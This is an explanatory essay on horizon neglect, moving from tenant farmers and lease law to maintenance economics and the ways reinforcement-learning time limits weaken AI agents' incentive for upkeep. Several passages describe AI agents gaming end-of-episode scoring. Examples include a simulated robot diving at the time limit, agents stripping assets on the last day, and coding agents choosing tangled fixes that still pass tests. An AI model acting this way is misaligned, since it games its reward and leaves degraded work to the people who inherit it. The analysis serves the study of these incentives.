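# Short horizons and neglected upkeep in AI agents and AI companies

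## What it means to neglect a long-lived asset

A decision-maker who is judged only on results up to a certain date gains nothing directly from spending that pays off after it. Economists have studied the consequences for about a century, first among tenants, who look after farmland and buildings they will hand back, and then among company managers, who eventually leave. The question now also arises for AI agents, because developers train and test them in runs that end at a set point, and for the companies that build them.

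A tenant with one year left on a lease may have little reason to replace a failing roof, even when the work would add more to the building's value than it costs. Estates Gazette reported a dispute over a roof that would cost £84,364 to replace. The unit had virtually no letting value as it stood and would be worth about £140,000 or £150,000 once repaired, so the work was worth doing for whoever held the building afterwards. That lease obliged the tenant to repair. Suppose it had not, and suppose a sound roof is worth £10,000 a year to the tenant (an invented figure). With one year left, the tenant would be paying £84,364 for £10,000 of benefit, and would put up with the leaks instead. With twenty years left, the benefit would be £200,000, less something for the wait, and the tenant would probably replace the roof.

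In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Pigou described this as a gap between the total return on an investment and the return to the person who makes it. He reckoned that if a lease lets the tenant hand back the property in any condition, the tenant loses nearly all of the benefit that comes after the lease ends. The gap is small early in a long lease, because the effects of most repairs wear off before the tenant leaves. It can be very large in the last years of a long lease and throughout a short one. Pigou noted that farmers near the end of a tenancy often took so much out of the soil that yields stayed low for some years.

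### The terms

The *horizon* is the last date whose results count for the decision-maker. A *fixed horizon* is a set date that gets closer as time passes, like the end of a lease. A *rolling horizon* stays the same number of periods ahead, as with a manager who always cares about the next four quarters. AI researchers often use the word differently. In *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work on long tasks, a task's horizon is the number of steps it requires. A task can have a long horizon in this sense but a short one in the first. For example, a job of five thousand steps may leave behind code that people use for years, even though nothing after the last step counts toward the score.

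A *long-lived asset* is anything that yields benefits over many periods but deteriorates, such as a machine, a code base, customer goodwill, or a security system. *Depreciation* is the condition it loses each period if nobody maintains it. *Upkeep* is money or effort spent now to keep the asset productive later.

The *owner* is the person or body that bears the results beyond the decision-maker's horizon, whether or not they hold legal title. Contract theorists call the owner the principal and the hired party the agent. But "agent" now mostly suggests software, so "manager" and "contractor" are clearer names for hired people and firms.

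*Terminal value* is the amount credited to the decision-maker for the state of the asset at the horizon. A bare lease sets it at zero. *CEO Arena* (2026) simulates a market in which eight AI systems run competing firms for 500 days. At the end, leftover inventory earns a salvage credit, but a firm's stock of knowledge earns no direct credit, even though it decays so slowly (about 0.045% a day) that nearly 80% of it would remain without any new contributions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses a more careful closing valuation for its simulated produce wholesaler. The scoring writes off stock that will spoil before anyone buys it, and it deducts a reserve for 28 days of lost future demand where short deliveries have shrunk customers' orders. The researchers added both adjustments to stop an AI system from gaming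 the end of the quarter.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes current agents as language models that plan, call tools, interact with external systems and make decisions over many turns. *Reward* is the number a training or test procedure uses to measure the agent's success. An *episode* is one run of the task, after which the procedure settles the score and usually resets the environment.

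The *discount factor*, written γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 on a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. A value near zero makes an agent short-sighted, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers another reading, in which γ stands for the assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. With rewards r(1) to r(T), a horizon at period T and a terminal value V, the decision-maker's total is

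r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·[r(T) + V]

This sum leaves out whatever the asset yields after period T unless V includes it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same point about AI training: when the length of an episode is fixed, the agent's objective excludes anything after the time limit. A horizon therefore differs from discounting, although both make a decision-maker look impatient. With a weekly γ of 0.99, a payoff one year away keeps about 59% of its weight, but a payoff one week past the horizon has zero weight if there is no terminal value.

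### Three causes that look alike

A landlord who takes back a building with an old, patched roof cannot tell by looking at it why the tenant didn't replace it. The tenant may have correctly calculated that a new roof would pay off too late to benefit them. That would be *horizon neglect*, which means leaving upkeep undone because its return falls after the decision-maker's horizon, even though the owner would want it done.

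*Planning failure* is a different problem. It means leaving upkeep undone even though it would have been worthwhile within the decision-maker's own horizon. For example, a tenant with twenty years left on the lease buys another bucket every winter to catch the leaks, although a new roof would have paid for itself well before the lease ended. The tenant either never worked this out or did and never acted on it.

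Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, isolated something close to planning failure in language models. Their task was to answer questions by following links through a graph of facts, and they gave the model a portion of the graph that certainly contained a correct path. Nothing was uncertain and every payoff lay inside the run. They kept the model fixed and varied only how it chose its next link. Picking the best-looking link at each step worked rapidly worse as the path got longer, while choosing after a short simulated look ahead held up better. When the experimenters forced a correct first step, the difference between the methods disappeared. They also proved that a rule of taking the highest immediate score can lose by any margin one cares to name, even over two steps. (That language models reason by such a rule is a modelling assumption of theirs, and the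 default model in these experiments was a small one, so the result shows that the failure can occur and says less about how common it is in the strongest systems.)

Another problem is *hidden information*, where upkeep earns no credit because nobody can see it. The tenant resealed every joint from the inside, but the landlord looks up from the car park and sees an old roof. Pigou gives a clearer example from Ireland, where courts set fair rents and often based them on what a farm was producing at the time of the review, when they should have used what it could produce. Two brothers had divided a farm into shares of equal value, and the good farmer got a rent reduction of 7½ per cent while the bad one got 17½ per cent.

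Hidden information can also cause real neglect. Pigou worried that tenants would deliberately let their holdings deteriorate to win a lower rent. Even when tenants don't do this, an owner who cannot judge an asset's condition cannot credit anyone for maintaining it. The asset's terminal value to the tenant then drops to zero, so a tenant in the last year of a lease again has reason to catch leaks in buckets instead of repairing them. Inspecting the asset would address this problem more directly than lengthening the lease.

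### Changing only the horizon

The cleanest way to find horizon neglect is to change only the horizon. Researchers can give two groups of decision-makers the same asset in the same condition, with the same cash and information. They can tell one group that the job ends on day 50 and the other that it ends on day 500, then compare what the groups spend on upkeep on day 40. The upkeep has to pay back after day 50 and well before day 500, because otherwise the horizon might not affect whether it is worth doing.

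Comparing runs on the same day matters because much besides the time remaining changes over a run. Roofs age and need more work, cash runs down, and an AI agent has a longer history to keep track of. A decline in upkeep toward the end of a single run still suggests horizon neglect, because such neglect should get worse as a fixed end date approaches, but these other changes could also explain it.

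Two further interventions help to separate the causes, and the predictions run roughly like this:

| What the experimenter does | Horizon neglect | Planning failure | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the horizon later | Upkeep rises | Little change | Little change, since the work was going on already |
| Helps the decision-maker work out later payoffs | Little change, or upkeep falls | Upkeep rises | Little change |
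| Inspects the asset closely | Condition is poor | Condition is poor | Condition is better than it looked |

Real cases will not fit the table neatly. A poor planner may still respond to "you have plenty of time" by spending more, and one decision-maker can have two of these problems at once.

The experimenter also has to measure upkeep itself. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) cut its simulated software startup from 500 days to 50 and told the AI agents to maximise cash over the shorter period. This is very nearly the right experiment, but the reported result was cash, and a poor balance on day 50 could come from spending too much on the product or too little. A small version of the experiment happened by accident in one run of Shi and colleagues' 365-day online shop, when an agent misremembered day 285 as the end and stopped filling empty product slots with 83 days left. This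 is only one run, and filling slots is closer to new investment than to upkeep, but the agent's belief about the end date seems to have been what changed.

A reaction to the end date is good evidence that the date matters to the decision-maker, but it is a shaky basis for estimating the discount factor, γ. Economists often assume that people's reactions to a change that affects only future payoffs reveal how heavily they discount. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, showed that each such comparison gives an equation for the discount factor that can have more than one solution.

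An AI system may act on a different horizon from the one in its scoring rule. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tests this by having a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, in which defecting always raises the reward at the current step and lowers it at the next. The experimenters intended the learner to maximise only the current step's reward, so it should have defected every time. Some learning algorithms produced cooperation anyway, as though the next step counted. An announced end date therefore needs to be checked against the system's behaviour, and a null result might only mean that the system never took the date into account.

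### When running an asset down is right

Stopping upkeep is often sensible. If a landlord is going to demolish a building in the spring, a new roof is a waste of money, whoever pays for it.

English law follows the same principle. Section 18 of the *Landlord and Tenant Act 1927* limits a landlord's damages for disrepair to the fall in the value of the reversion, the landlord's interest in getting the premises back. It also rules out damages for leaving premises unrepaired at the end of a lease if they would have been pulled down then or soon after, or if structural alterations would have made the repairs valueless. The limit made no difference in the roof dispute, because the repair cost less than the value lost. If the repaired unit had been worth only £30,000, the landlord could have claimed no more than about that, however much the roofer charged.

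Lawyers divide this statutory section into two limbs. Wilberforce Chambers' *Hot Topics in Property Law 2008* (2008) explains that the limit on damages is the "objective" limb, since the market determines the loss and the landlord's actual intentions are not directly relevant. The demolition rule is the "subjective" limb. The distinction is also useful outside property law. A typical buyer might pay a lot for a well-kept code base even if the company that owns it plans to retire the program next month and so has no reason to want it tidy.

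Falling investment near the end of a game isn't proof of neglect either. In *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game for AI agents, only the final score counts, so a strong strategy invests in productive capacity early and turns assets into points in the late rounds. A player still building capacity on the last turn would be playing badly.

Neglect is how far the upkeep an asset receives falls short of what its owner would have chosen, knowing what the decision-maker knew. By this definition, a simulated business is a slightly odd place to look for neglect. If the environment is deleted when the episode ends, an AI agent that strips the shop of its assets on the last day harms no one, because nobody inherits it. The worry is that the agent might carry the habit into work where somebody does inherit the result. The owner's choice is also a narrower standard than Pigou's, which was the national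 dividend and so included losses to outsiders, such as a neighbour with a damp wall. For a security system that guards other people's data, the two standards could lead to quite different judgements about what counts as neglect.

### The assets in question

Code is the obvious long-lived asset for AI agents, because it lasts beyond the session in which an agent writes it. Whoever changes the program next has to work with its structure, tests and shortcuts.

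Customer relations are another long-lived asset. The wholesaler that Bansal and colleagues simulate sells perishable stock, which lasts 7 to 240 days, to six restaurant and catering accounts. In some quarters, it loses two-thirds of their order volume after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short. The online shop in *MerchantBench* has a store rating that affects demand. The rating gives older orders less weight, so a good rating fades without new satisfied customers. The benchmark's final score consists of cash, the security deposit, funds in transit and money owed, and leaves out the rating. *CEO-Bench* grades only on cash, though product quality and reputation bring in customers during the run.

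Skills are also long-lived assets. Some agent frameworks let a model keep notes and write reusable procedures, which save work later if the agent revises them but mislead it if they become outdated.

AI developers have larger assets and less definite horizons. Data centres need power, cooling and replacement chips. Security needs patching and monitoring for as long as there is something to steal. Research may take years to produce results and depends on people who can leave. A reputation for reliable and honest dealing takes a long time to build and can be lost in a week. The horizon might end at a product launch, a funding round or the day a manager's shares vest. The owner is also harder to identify than the roof's, because shareholders, later managers, customers and the public may all live with the results, and they would not all choose the same amount of upkeep.

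## When upkeep stops paying

Suppose a tenant farmer drains a field with ditches that slowly silt up. Clearing one stretch of ditch costs £1,000, and the drier ground adds £300 to the next year's profit. That gain then shrinks by 10% a year as the silt returns, to £270, then £243, and so on. We can use these invented figures to work out when a farmer on a fixed lease should stop clearing.

### Working backward from the end

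The last year of the lease is the easiest place to start. Clearing a stretch in that year pays nothing before the farmer leaves, so it is worth 0 to her. With one payoff year left, it is worth 0.3. With two left, it pays 0.3 next year and leaves her with 0.9 of a stretch that has one payment still to come, so it is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57. Every step back follows the same pattern. If v(n) is the value of a clearing with n payoff years left, then

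v(n) = 0.3 + 0.9·v(n − 1), with v(0) = 0

and the payments add up to

v(n) = 3(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This comes to 0.81 with three payoff years left and 1.03 with four. A clearing costs 1, so the farmer stops once only three payoff years remain. On a twenty-year lease, her last clearing is in year 16.

Suppose the field has ten working stretches and she has the labour to clear one a year, which exactly replaces what silts up. After she stops, the number of working stretches falls to 9, 8.1 and 7.29, and is 6.56 when she hands back the field. Skipping four clearings saves her £4,000 and costs her £1,683 in lost profit, so she gains £2,317. The landlord, if he is patient and keeps the field for good, loses £10,317. Together they lose £8,000.

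The length of the lease doesn't change this final stretch. The farmer skips four clearings on a twenty-year lease and four on a hundred-year lease, but on a lease of four years or less she never clears the ditches. This is a numerical example of Pigou's point about short leases. An experimenter who changes only the horizon and compares upkeep ten years before the earlier end date would find no difference, even though the farmer will neglect the ditches near the end of either lease.

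In this example, the stopping date depends much more on what a clearing costs than on how long it lasts. If a clearing cost £2,000, it would need eleven payoff years instead of four. If the ditches silted up by only 2% a year, a £1,000 clearing would still need four, because three payments of at most £300 can't cover it. The period of neglect would be no longer, but each clearing would be worth £15,000 over its whole life, so the joint loss from skipping four of them would rise from £8,000 to £56,000.

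### A horizon that moves

Suppose instead that the farmer has a rolling horizon and always counts three years ahead. A clearing is then worth 0.81 to her every year, so she never clears, and after seven years the field has fewer than five working stretches. If she counts four years ahead, a clearing is worth 1.03 and she clears every year. One more year of foresight takes her from never clearing to always clearing, whereas one more year on a fixed lease only delays the date she stops by a year.

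Each spring, the farmer with a four-year horizon plans to clear one stretch and then stop, because next year's clearing would have only three years to pay off within her current window. By the next spring the window has moved forward a year, so she clears again. Her written plan would look like a plan for neglect, but she never carries out the part where she stops clearing.

Engineers control industrial processes in much the same way. In model predictive control, a controller solves a planning problem over a limited window at every time step. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022) notes that the resulting performance can be far from optimal. If the best way to run the system is to hold it steady, the average loss shrinks toward zero as the window gets longer. In the ditch example, the loss disappears all at once when the window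 reaches four years, but most systems have no such clear cutoff, so engineers have to find out how long a window they need. Faulwasser and Zanon (2020), in *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?*, suggest a way to approximate the shortest window that keeps a system stable.

### Impatience without an end date

Now suppose the farmer will hold the field forever but discounts later payoffs by a factor γ each year. A clearing is worth

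0.3γ + 0.3·0.9·γ² + 0.3·0.9²·γ³ + … = 0.3γ / (1 − 0.9γ)

This is at least 1 when 1.2γ is at least 1, so upkeep pays only if γ is at least 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is a common way to turn a discount factor into a length of time. It is the sum of the weights on this year and all later ones, and at γ = 1/1.2 it is six years. The farmer with a fixed lease needed only four payoff years because she gave each full weight, while the discounting farmer marks down even next year's £300. The effective horizon is therefore a rough guide, and a decision-maker with an effective horizon of six years won't necessarily behave like one whose job ends in six years.

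Discounting also makes the final stretch of a fixed lease longer:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Payoff years needed before a clearing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 4 |
| 0.95 | 20 years | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 years | 6 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 years | 10 |
| 0.83 | 5.9 years | Never pays |

Whether the silted ditches count as neglect depends on what the landlord wants. If he also discounts at 0.8, he wouldn't want the work done.

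### Paying for what is left

The landlord could instead give the ditches a terminal value, by paying the farmer an amount s for each stretch still working when she leaves. The backward calculation is the same except that it starts from s instead of 0, and the value of a clearing becomes

v(n) = 3 + (s − 3)·0.9ⁿ

| Payoff years left | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
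| 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.54 | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.69 | 3.00 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 3.35 |

At s = 3 the term containing n disappears. A clearing is then worth 3 in every year, the same as it is worth to a patient landlord, so the end of the lease no longer matters.

A much smaller payment, s = 1, is enough to keep the farmer clearing to the end, although she only breaks even in the final year. But s = 1 works only for this particular job. Suppose one stretch runs through stony ground and costs £2,000 to clear. Clearing it is worth £3,000 to the landlord, but at s = 1 the farmer refuses throughout the last seven years. Only s = 3 leads her to accept every job worth doing and reject the rest.

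Paying too much causes the opposite mistake, which is doing upkeep that costs more than it adds. At s = 4 the farmer would take on a £3,500 job in the last seven years of the lease, though it adds only £3,000 of value. She would turn it down earlier, when the payment was further off. The landlord therefore has to know what a working stretch is worth, which also depends on his patience. If he discounts at 0.95, the right payment falls from £3,000 to about £1,970. He also has to be able to count working stretches, or the farmer may just tidy the ones he can see from the road. Contracts can include a payment of this kind, and AI training procedures can include a similar score, but both face these difficulties.

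### A machine for sale

Economists had worked out a version of this problem by the 1960s, with a resale price in place of the landlord's payment. Thompson (1968), in *Optimal Maintenance Policy and Sale Date of a Machine*, modified an earlier model by Näslund in which a machine's owner chooses how much preventive maintenance to do and when to sell. Maintenance slows the machine's decline, and the owner wants to maximise the discounted value of what it produces plus its discounted sale price. Thompson found that the best maintenance policy is "bang-bang", which means doing as much as possible or none at all. The same is true of the farmer's ditches, because each clearing costs the same and brings the same return however many the farmer does.

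Flood (1998), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Renewable Facilities*, gives a compact solution. Let r be the yearly income from one unit of the machine's condition, b the discount rate, p the sale price of a unit and c the cost of restoring one. With T − t years until the sale, an extra unit of condition is worth

μ(t) = μ* + (p − μ*)·e^(−b(T − t)), where μ* = r/b

This formula has the same form as the one for the ditches, with the sale price p in place of s and μ*, the value of a unit held forever, in place of 3. Repairs pay whenever μ is above c. The machine loses a fixed amount of condition each year, so the effect of a repair doesn't fade as a cleared ditch's does, and only discounting makes distant years matter less.

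Flood's first example is a facility that the owner will sell after 20 years, with b = 0.1 and r = 0.18. A unit of condition is worth 1.8 to someone who keeps the facility forever, costs 1.6 to restore and sells for 1. Repairs are worthwhile for about the first six years, and the owner lets the facility decline for the remaining fourteen. The end date affects so much of the plan because 1.8 is only slightly more than 1.6. An owner who planned to sell after twelve years would make no repairs.

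In the second example the income is 0.06, so a unit is worth 0.6 to keep, while restoring it costs 0.8 and the sale price is still 1. Repairs aren't worth making for most of the period, but shortly before the sale the owner starts making what Flood calls "cosmetic" repairs. (Flood puts the start at year 14, though his formula gives about year 13.) If the buyer will earn the same income, the market price of condition is too high, and the owner is making the same mistake as the farmer at s = 4.

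In Thompson's model the owner also chooses the horizon, which is the date of sale. Flood's rule is that the owner should keep the facility as long as another year's income, less repairs and any fall in resale value, exceeds the interest the sale price could earn. Suppose nobody repairs the first facility. When new, it earns 0.18 a year, loses 0.06 in resale value and ties up money that could earn 0.10 in interest, which leaves a gain of 0.02. After about four years its condition has fallen to 0.75 and the gain has reached zero, so the owner should sell.

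A perfect resale market would remove the problem. If buyers always paid the present value of a facility's future earnings, no sale date would be better than any other, and the sale price would include the full value of the seller's upkeep. This is the s = 3 case, with the market setting the payment. Buyers would need to be able to judge the facility's condition and predict its earnings.

Upkeep usually fades more gradually than these all-or-nothing rules imply. When Flood assumes that each further repair costs more than the last and that wear slows as the facility ages, repairs taper off instead of stopping suddenly. In one profitable case, they fall from 0.24 at the start to 0.11 in year 20. Wakutsu (2011), in *Maintaining Capital in the Presence of Obsolescence*, similarly extends Thompson's model with diminishing returns to maintenance. If an asset would deteriorate faster than the owner's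 discount rate, the best level of upkeep falls steadily from the first day. If it would deteriorate more slowly, upkeep may rise for a while before it falls. Wakutsu estimates that US office buildings follow the second pattern, with maintenance spending rising from about $1.00 per square foot at age 4 to $2.30 at age 36, then falling to $1.80 by age 43.

Stopping upkeep just before a replacement can also be part of the best plan. In *Maintenance and Replacement*, Sethi (2021) models an owner who uses a series of machines over a fixed period and chooses how many to use, when to replace each one and how well to maintain it.

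### When a distant end leaves the middle alone

A farmer on a long lease behaves for most of it as though it had no end. *Turnpike theorems* give general conditions under which this happens. The name comes from a 1958 discussion of economic growth by Samuelson and his co-authors, which *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes at length. A driver may do best on minor roads for a short trip, but on a long trip it is better to join the turnpike, or toll motorway, and stay on it for most of the way, even if getting on and off adds some distance.

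The "motorway" here is the best steady state, meaning the best condition in which the decision-maker could hold the asset indefinitely. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, define the property by counting periods. Choose any distance from the steady state. The number of periods that the best plan spends further away than this has a limit, and the limit stays the same however long the plan runs. A stronger version puts a bound on the distance at each date t in a plan of length T:

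distance at t ≤ C·(ρᵗ + ρ^(T − t)), with ρ between 0 and 1

The first term is the effect of the starting condition, which fades over time. The second is the effect of the end date, which is tiny until the end is near. For the ditches ρ is 0.9, so if the farmer takes over a field with only four working stretches and clears one a year, the gap between four and ten shrinks by 10% a year. Trélat and Zuazua conclude that moving to the steady state, staying there, and leaving it just before the end comes close to the best plan.

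The best plan leaves the steady state at the end only in some cases. In Faulwasser and Grüne's model of a fishery, the fleet first brings the fish from any starting stock to a density of 2.75 in the model's units, then fishes at the rate that keeps it there. Because leftover fish earn nothing, the fleet finally fishes at the maximum rate until time runs out. More generally, a plan departs from the steady state when the credit for one more unit at the end differs from what that unit is worth in the steady state. The s = 3 result is a special case of this. Fixing the final stock can also force a departure. In one version of the model, the best density is 3.64 but the rules require exactly 3 at the end, so the fleet has to run the stock down to comply.

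Turnpike theorems need fairly strong assumptions. In *Linear turnpike theorem*, Trélat (2020) assumes a single best steady state that the decision-maker can reach from the starting condition and leave in time to meet any final condition. He also assumes strict dissipativity, which roughly means that time spent away from the steady state causes a loss that later gains can't make up. He considers this the hardest assumption to check in practice. If there are several good steady states, the starting condition may determine which one the plan approaches. Flood finds something similar for some buildings, where either keeping the building as new or letting it deteriorate can be worthwhile. An owner at the poorer of these two steady states may do better to stay there than to pay to move to the other.

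Even where a turnpike exists, it may lead to a steady state the owner dislikes, because that state is best by the decision-maker's own measure. A farmer who discounts at 0.8 moves toward a field with no working ditches, and a longer lease only gives her more time to get there. Theorems about discounted problems may also cover only some cases. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021), for example, establishes a turnpike near an equilibrium only for discount factors within a certain interval.

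### Permanent damage and uncertain endings

So far the landlord could always restore the field by clearing more ditches. Suppose instead that the field floods and permanently loses its topsoil if it ever has fewer than seven working stretches. The farmer on the twenty-year lease has 7.29 stretches in her last year and hands back 6.56. The field drops below seven only as her lease ends, so the landlord bears the whole loss.

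If the limit were 7.5, the flood would come in her last year, and she would prevent it by clearing once more in year 17. She would then hand back 7.29 stretches, and the field would flood just after she left. A threat of permanent damage can therefore increase upkeep, but only enough to delay the damage until after the horizon. The threat also gives the farmer who looks only three years ahead a reason to clear. She can foresee the flood, so she will keep the field just above the limit.

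Here the value of a clearing no longer depends only on the years left, because the clearing that keeps the field above the limit preserves the value of all the others. The farmer can still work backward from the end, but she has to consider every possible condition of the field in each year. A flat payment of £3,000 a stretch is wrong for the same reason, and the landlord would need a payment schedule that drops sharply at the limit.

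The turnpike result fails for a field that has already flooded, because clearing can no longer bring it back to ten stretches. Faulwasser and Grüne list the ability to get close to the steady state as a necessary condition. Trélat proves a weaker theorem for systems in which some quantities move only one way, such as the distance a vehicle has travelled. But the theorem applies only when neither the running costs nor the rest of the system depends on those quantities, so it doesn't cover damage that builds up and reduces the harvest.

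If the end date is uncertain and the lease has the same chance of ending each year, without warning, the farmer never gets closer to the end, so there is no final stretch in which she stops clearing. The chance that the lease continues takes the place of γ. She clears the ditches every year if the chance of the lease ending is at most one in six, and never clears them if it is higher. At one in twenty, she is still clearing them in the year she has to leave. If the landlord gives her three years' notice, she stops as soon as she receives it.

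The payment of £3,000 a stretch still works when the lease has a random end date, because it makes clearing a stretch worth the same in every year. Neither the farmer nor the landlord has to know when the lease will end.

The chance of ending may also change with time or with upkeep. *Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1971) studies a machine that produces the same output at any age but becomes more likely to fail as it gets older. Maintenance makes failure less likely, and a failed machine is junk. The best rate of maintenance never rises over the machine's life, though it may stay level for a time. The paper simplifies the problem by treating the probability of failure as a quantity that changes predictably. *The Machine Maintenance and Sale Age Model of Kamien and Schwartz Revisited* (Bensoussan and Sethi, 2007) models the random failures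 directly and arrives at the same maintenance and sale date for as long as the machine is running. It also adds a condition that guarantees the policy is the best one.

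## How training sets an AI agent's horizon

An AI agent's horizon comes from settings in its training program, some of which the programmer may have chosen only to save computing time. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent attempts a task many times while a training procedure makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. The agent learns nothing from consequences that don't affect the reward.

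### Where the horizon enters

Suppose a developer trains an agent to fix bugs in a billing program. Each episode starts with a fresh copy of the program and ends with a set of automated tests. The agent can take at most 100 actions per episode, such as editing a file or running a command.

The length of the episode is the most obvious limit. A shortcut that would cause trouble at action 101 costs the agent nothing.

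The discount factor, γ, can impose a shorter horizon. If γ is 0.99 per action, a reward 100 actions away keeps about 37% of its weight. At 0.9 it keeps less than 0.003%, so the final test result would have almost no effect on the agent's first edits.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, instead had their agents count a set number of future steps from wherever they were. They call this a fixed horizon, but it moves along with the agent, so it is a rolling horizon in the sense used here. The agent learns a separate value for each number of steps:

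value with h steps to go = next reward + γ × (value of the next state with h − 1 steps to go)

The value is zero when no steps remain, and the calculation works backward from there, as the farmer did from the end of her lease. The best action with five steps left may differ from the best action with fifty left, so the agent needs a separate plan for each number of steps remaining.

Most methods keep only one value per state and learn it from the value of the next state. At the end of an episode there is no next state, so software libraries usually use zero for its value. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) argues that zero is neutral only if rewards average about zero. If every step brings a penalty, ending the episode looks better than continuing, and a robot may learn to fail as quickly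 as it can. In one test, an agent had to balance a simulated double pendulum. With the zero convention, it scored about 8,662 on average when every reward was positive, but only about 36 when a constant offset made every reward negative. After Kobayashi replaced the zero with a deliberately pessimistic estimate, the averages were 9,358 with positive rewards and 8,132 with negative ones.

Under the zero convention, the condition of the billing program after the last action adds nothing to the agent's total reward, so the agent has as little incentive for upkeep as a tenant with a bare lease.

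The reset then removes any chance that poor upkeep will cause the agent trouble later. A programmer who leaves a tangle on Friday has to work in it on Monday. The training procedure deletes the agent's tangle and supplies a clean copy, so even an agent with γ = 1 never gains experience of working with what it left behind. (Some training set-ups do let effects leak from one episode into the next, which changes the incentives.)

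### Telling the agent the time

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* covers two situations that standard software tended to treat as the same. Sometimes the task itself ends at the time limit. In other cases the task would continue, but the programmer cuts it short only to give the agent more varied practice.

For tasks that really end, the researchers added the remaining time to the agent's input. If V(s, n) is the estimated value of state s with n steps left, then after a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, training moves the old estimate toward this target:

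- r, if the episode has ended for any reason
- r + γ·V(s′, n − 1), otherwise

Without a clock, the agent has to learn a single value for a state that is worth a lot early in the episode and little near the end. In a small example with two states, jumping from the first to the second gives a reward of 1, but every step spent in the second gives a reward of −1, and the agent can't go back. The best plan is to wait and jump on the very last step. An agent with a clock can learn this, but without one, the best it can do is never jump.

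The researchers compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, and the clock improved scores on many of them. A one-legged robot called Hopper, which earned reward for moving forward, also learned to use the clock to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit, which the researchers call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The robot without a clock didn't learn the dive.

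The robot's balance is a long-lived asset, which it gives up by diving at the end, when it will no longer need it. If the owner wanted a robot that keeps walking, this would be as clear a case of horizon neglect as the farmer's last four years. With the clock, the agent got better at its stated task and also learned when neglect would benefit it.

For tasks that would go on, the researchers used a different target:

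- r, if the task itself has ended, for example because the robot fell
- r + γ·V(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

This method is called *partial-episode bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping means learning one estimate from another. When time runs out, the agent now gets credit for its own estimate of what its situation is worth from then on. The agent learns this terminal value from experience, whereas the landlord had to work out a payment in advance.

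After training this way in episodes of only 200 steps, Hopper could keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in 1,000-step tests the agent reached far more targets than one trained with the standard rule.

The two targets led to different plans in a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move cost 1 and an episode lasted three steps. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time to get there and otherwise stayed still. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping headed for the goal worth 50, even from squares more than three steps away from it.

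Partial-episode bootstrapping depends on a reliable estimate of the value beyond the cut-off, so the agent needs experience of situations like those it would meet there. This is why the researchers recommend varied starting points. The billing program poses a further difficulty because tidy code mainly helps whoever makes the next change, whereas Hopper's balance helps Hopper continue the same task. The agent's estimate would include that benefit to later changes only if its training covered a series of changes to the same program.

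### Language models and the clock

A language-model agent rewarded for a final test result has all four of these limits. *Engagement Process (2026)* describes a standard recipe that gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In that experiment, the model could write at most 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The billing agent is rewarded for passing the tests instead of for giving a correct answer. Every edit gets credit according to the final result, so the agent has no reason to plan beyond its last action. A readable fix and a tangled one earn the same reward of 1 if both pass. If the readable fix takes more steps and might hit the length limit, the tangled one is the better choice for earning the reward. Some developers add a score for code quality, which would change this calculation if the score measured what later programmers need.

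Partial-episode bootstrapping may be harder to apply. A training method that learns only from the scores of finished runs may have no estimate of a state's value to add at the cut-off. Later work on language models seems to have concentrated instead on telling the model how much time is left.

*Timely Machine (2026)* trained a small language model to check its remaining time with a tool. When the experimenters cut the time budget by a quarter, the model adjusted its reasoning and finished more tasks on time than Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size without this training. A somewhat larger model almost completely ignored the instructions to use tools. *BAGEN (2026)* tested whether five frontier models could estimate a range for the resources they still needed, and identified errors in these estimates as the central open problem. *AgentTime (2026)* cites a separate test in which agents misjudged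 how old their information was even when they had timestamps.

An agent that can't tell when its run is about to end can't time its neglect as precisely as Hopper did. Some language-model agents may therefore keep up their standards until the end only because they don't know how much time is left. If so, giving agents better clocks could make end-of-run neglect more common, although it would also help them finish useful work before a deadline.

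### The horizon a deployed agent acts on

Once training stops, the agent usually receives no more reward. It keeps the habits it learned, which may suit a longer or shorter horizon than the one in the scoring rule.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about deliberately short-sighted training, gives the example of language models, which write coherent paragraphs although developers train them to predict the next token. The models' habits work over a much longer span than their training target. Similarly, a coding agent might maintain a program well because it learned from the work of careful programmers, even if its later training rewarded only test results. An agent could also maintain a program poorly if it kept using quick fixes that it had learned on disposable copies.

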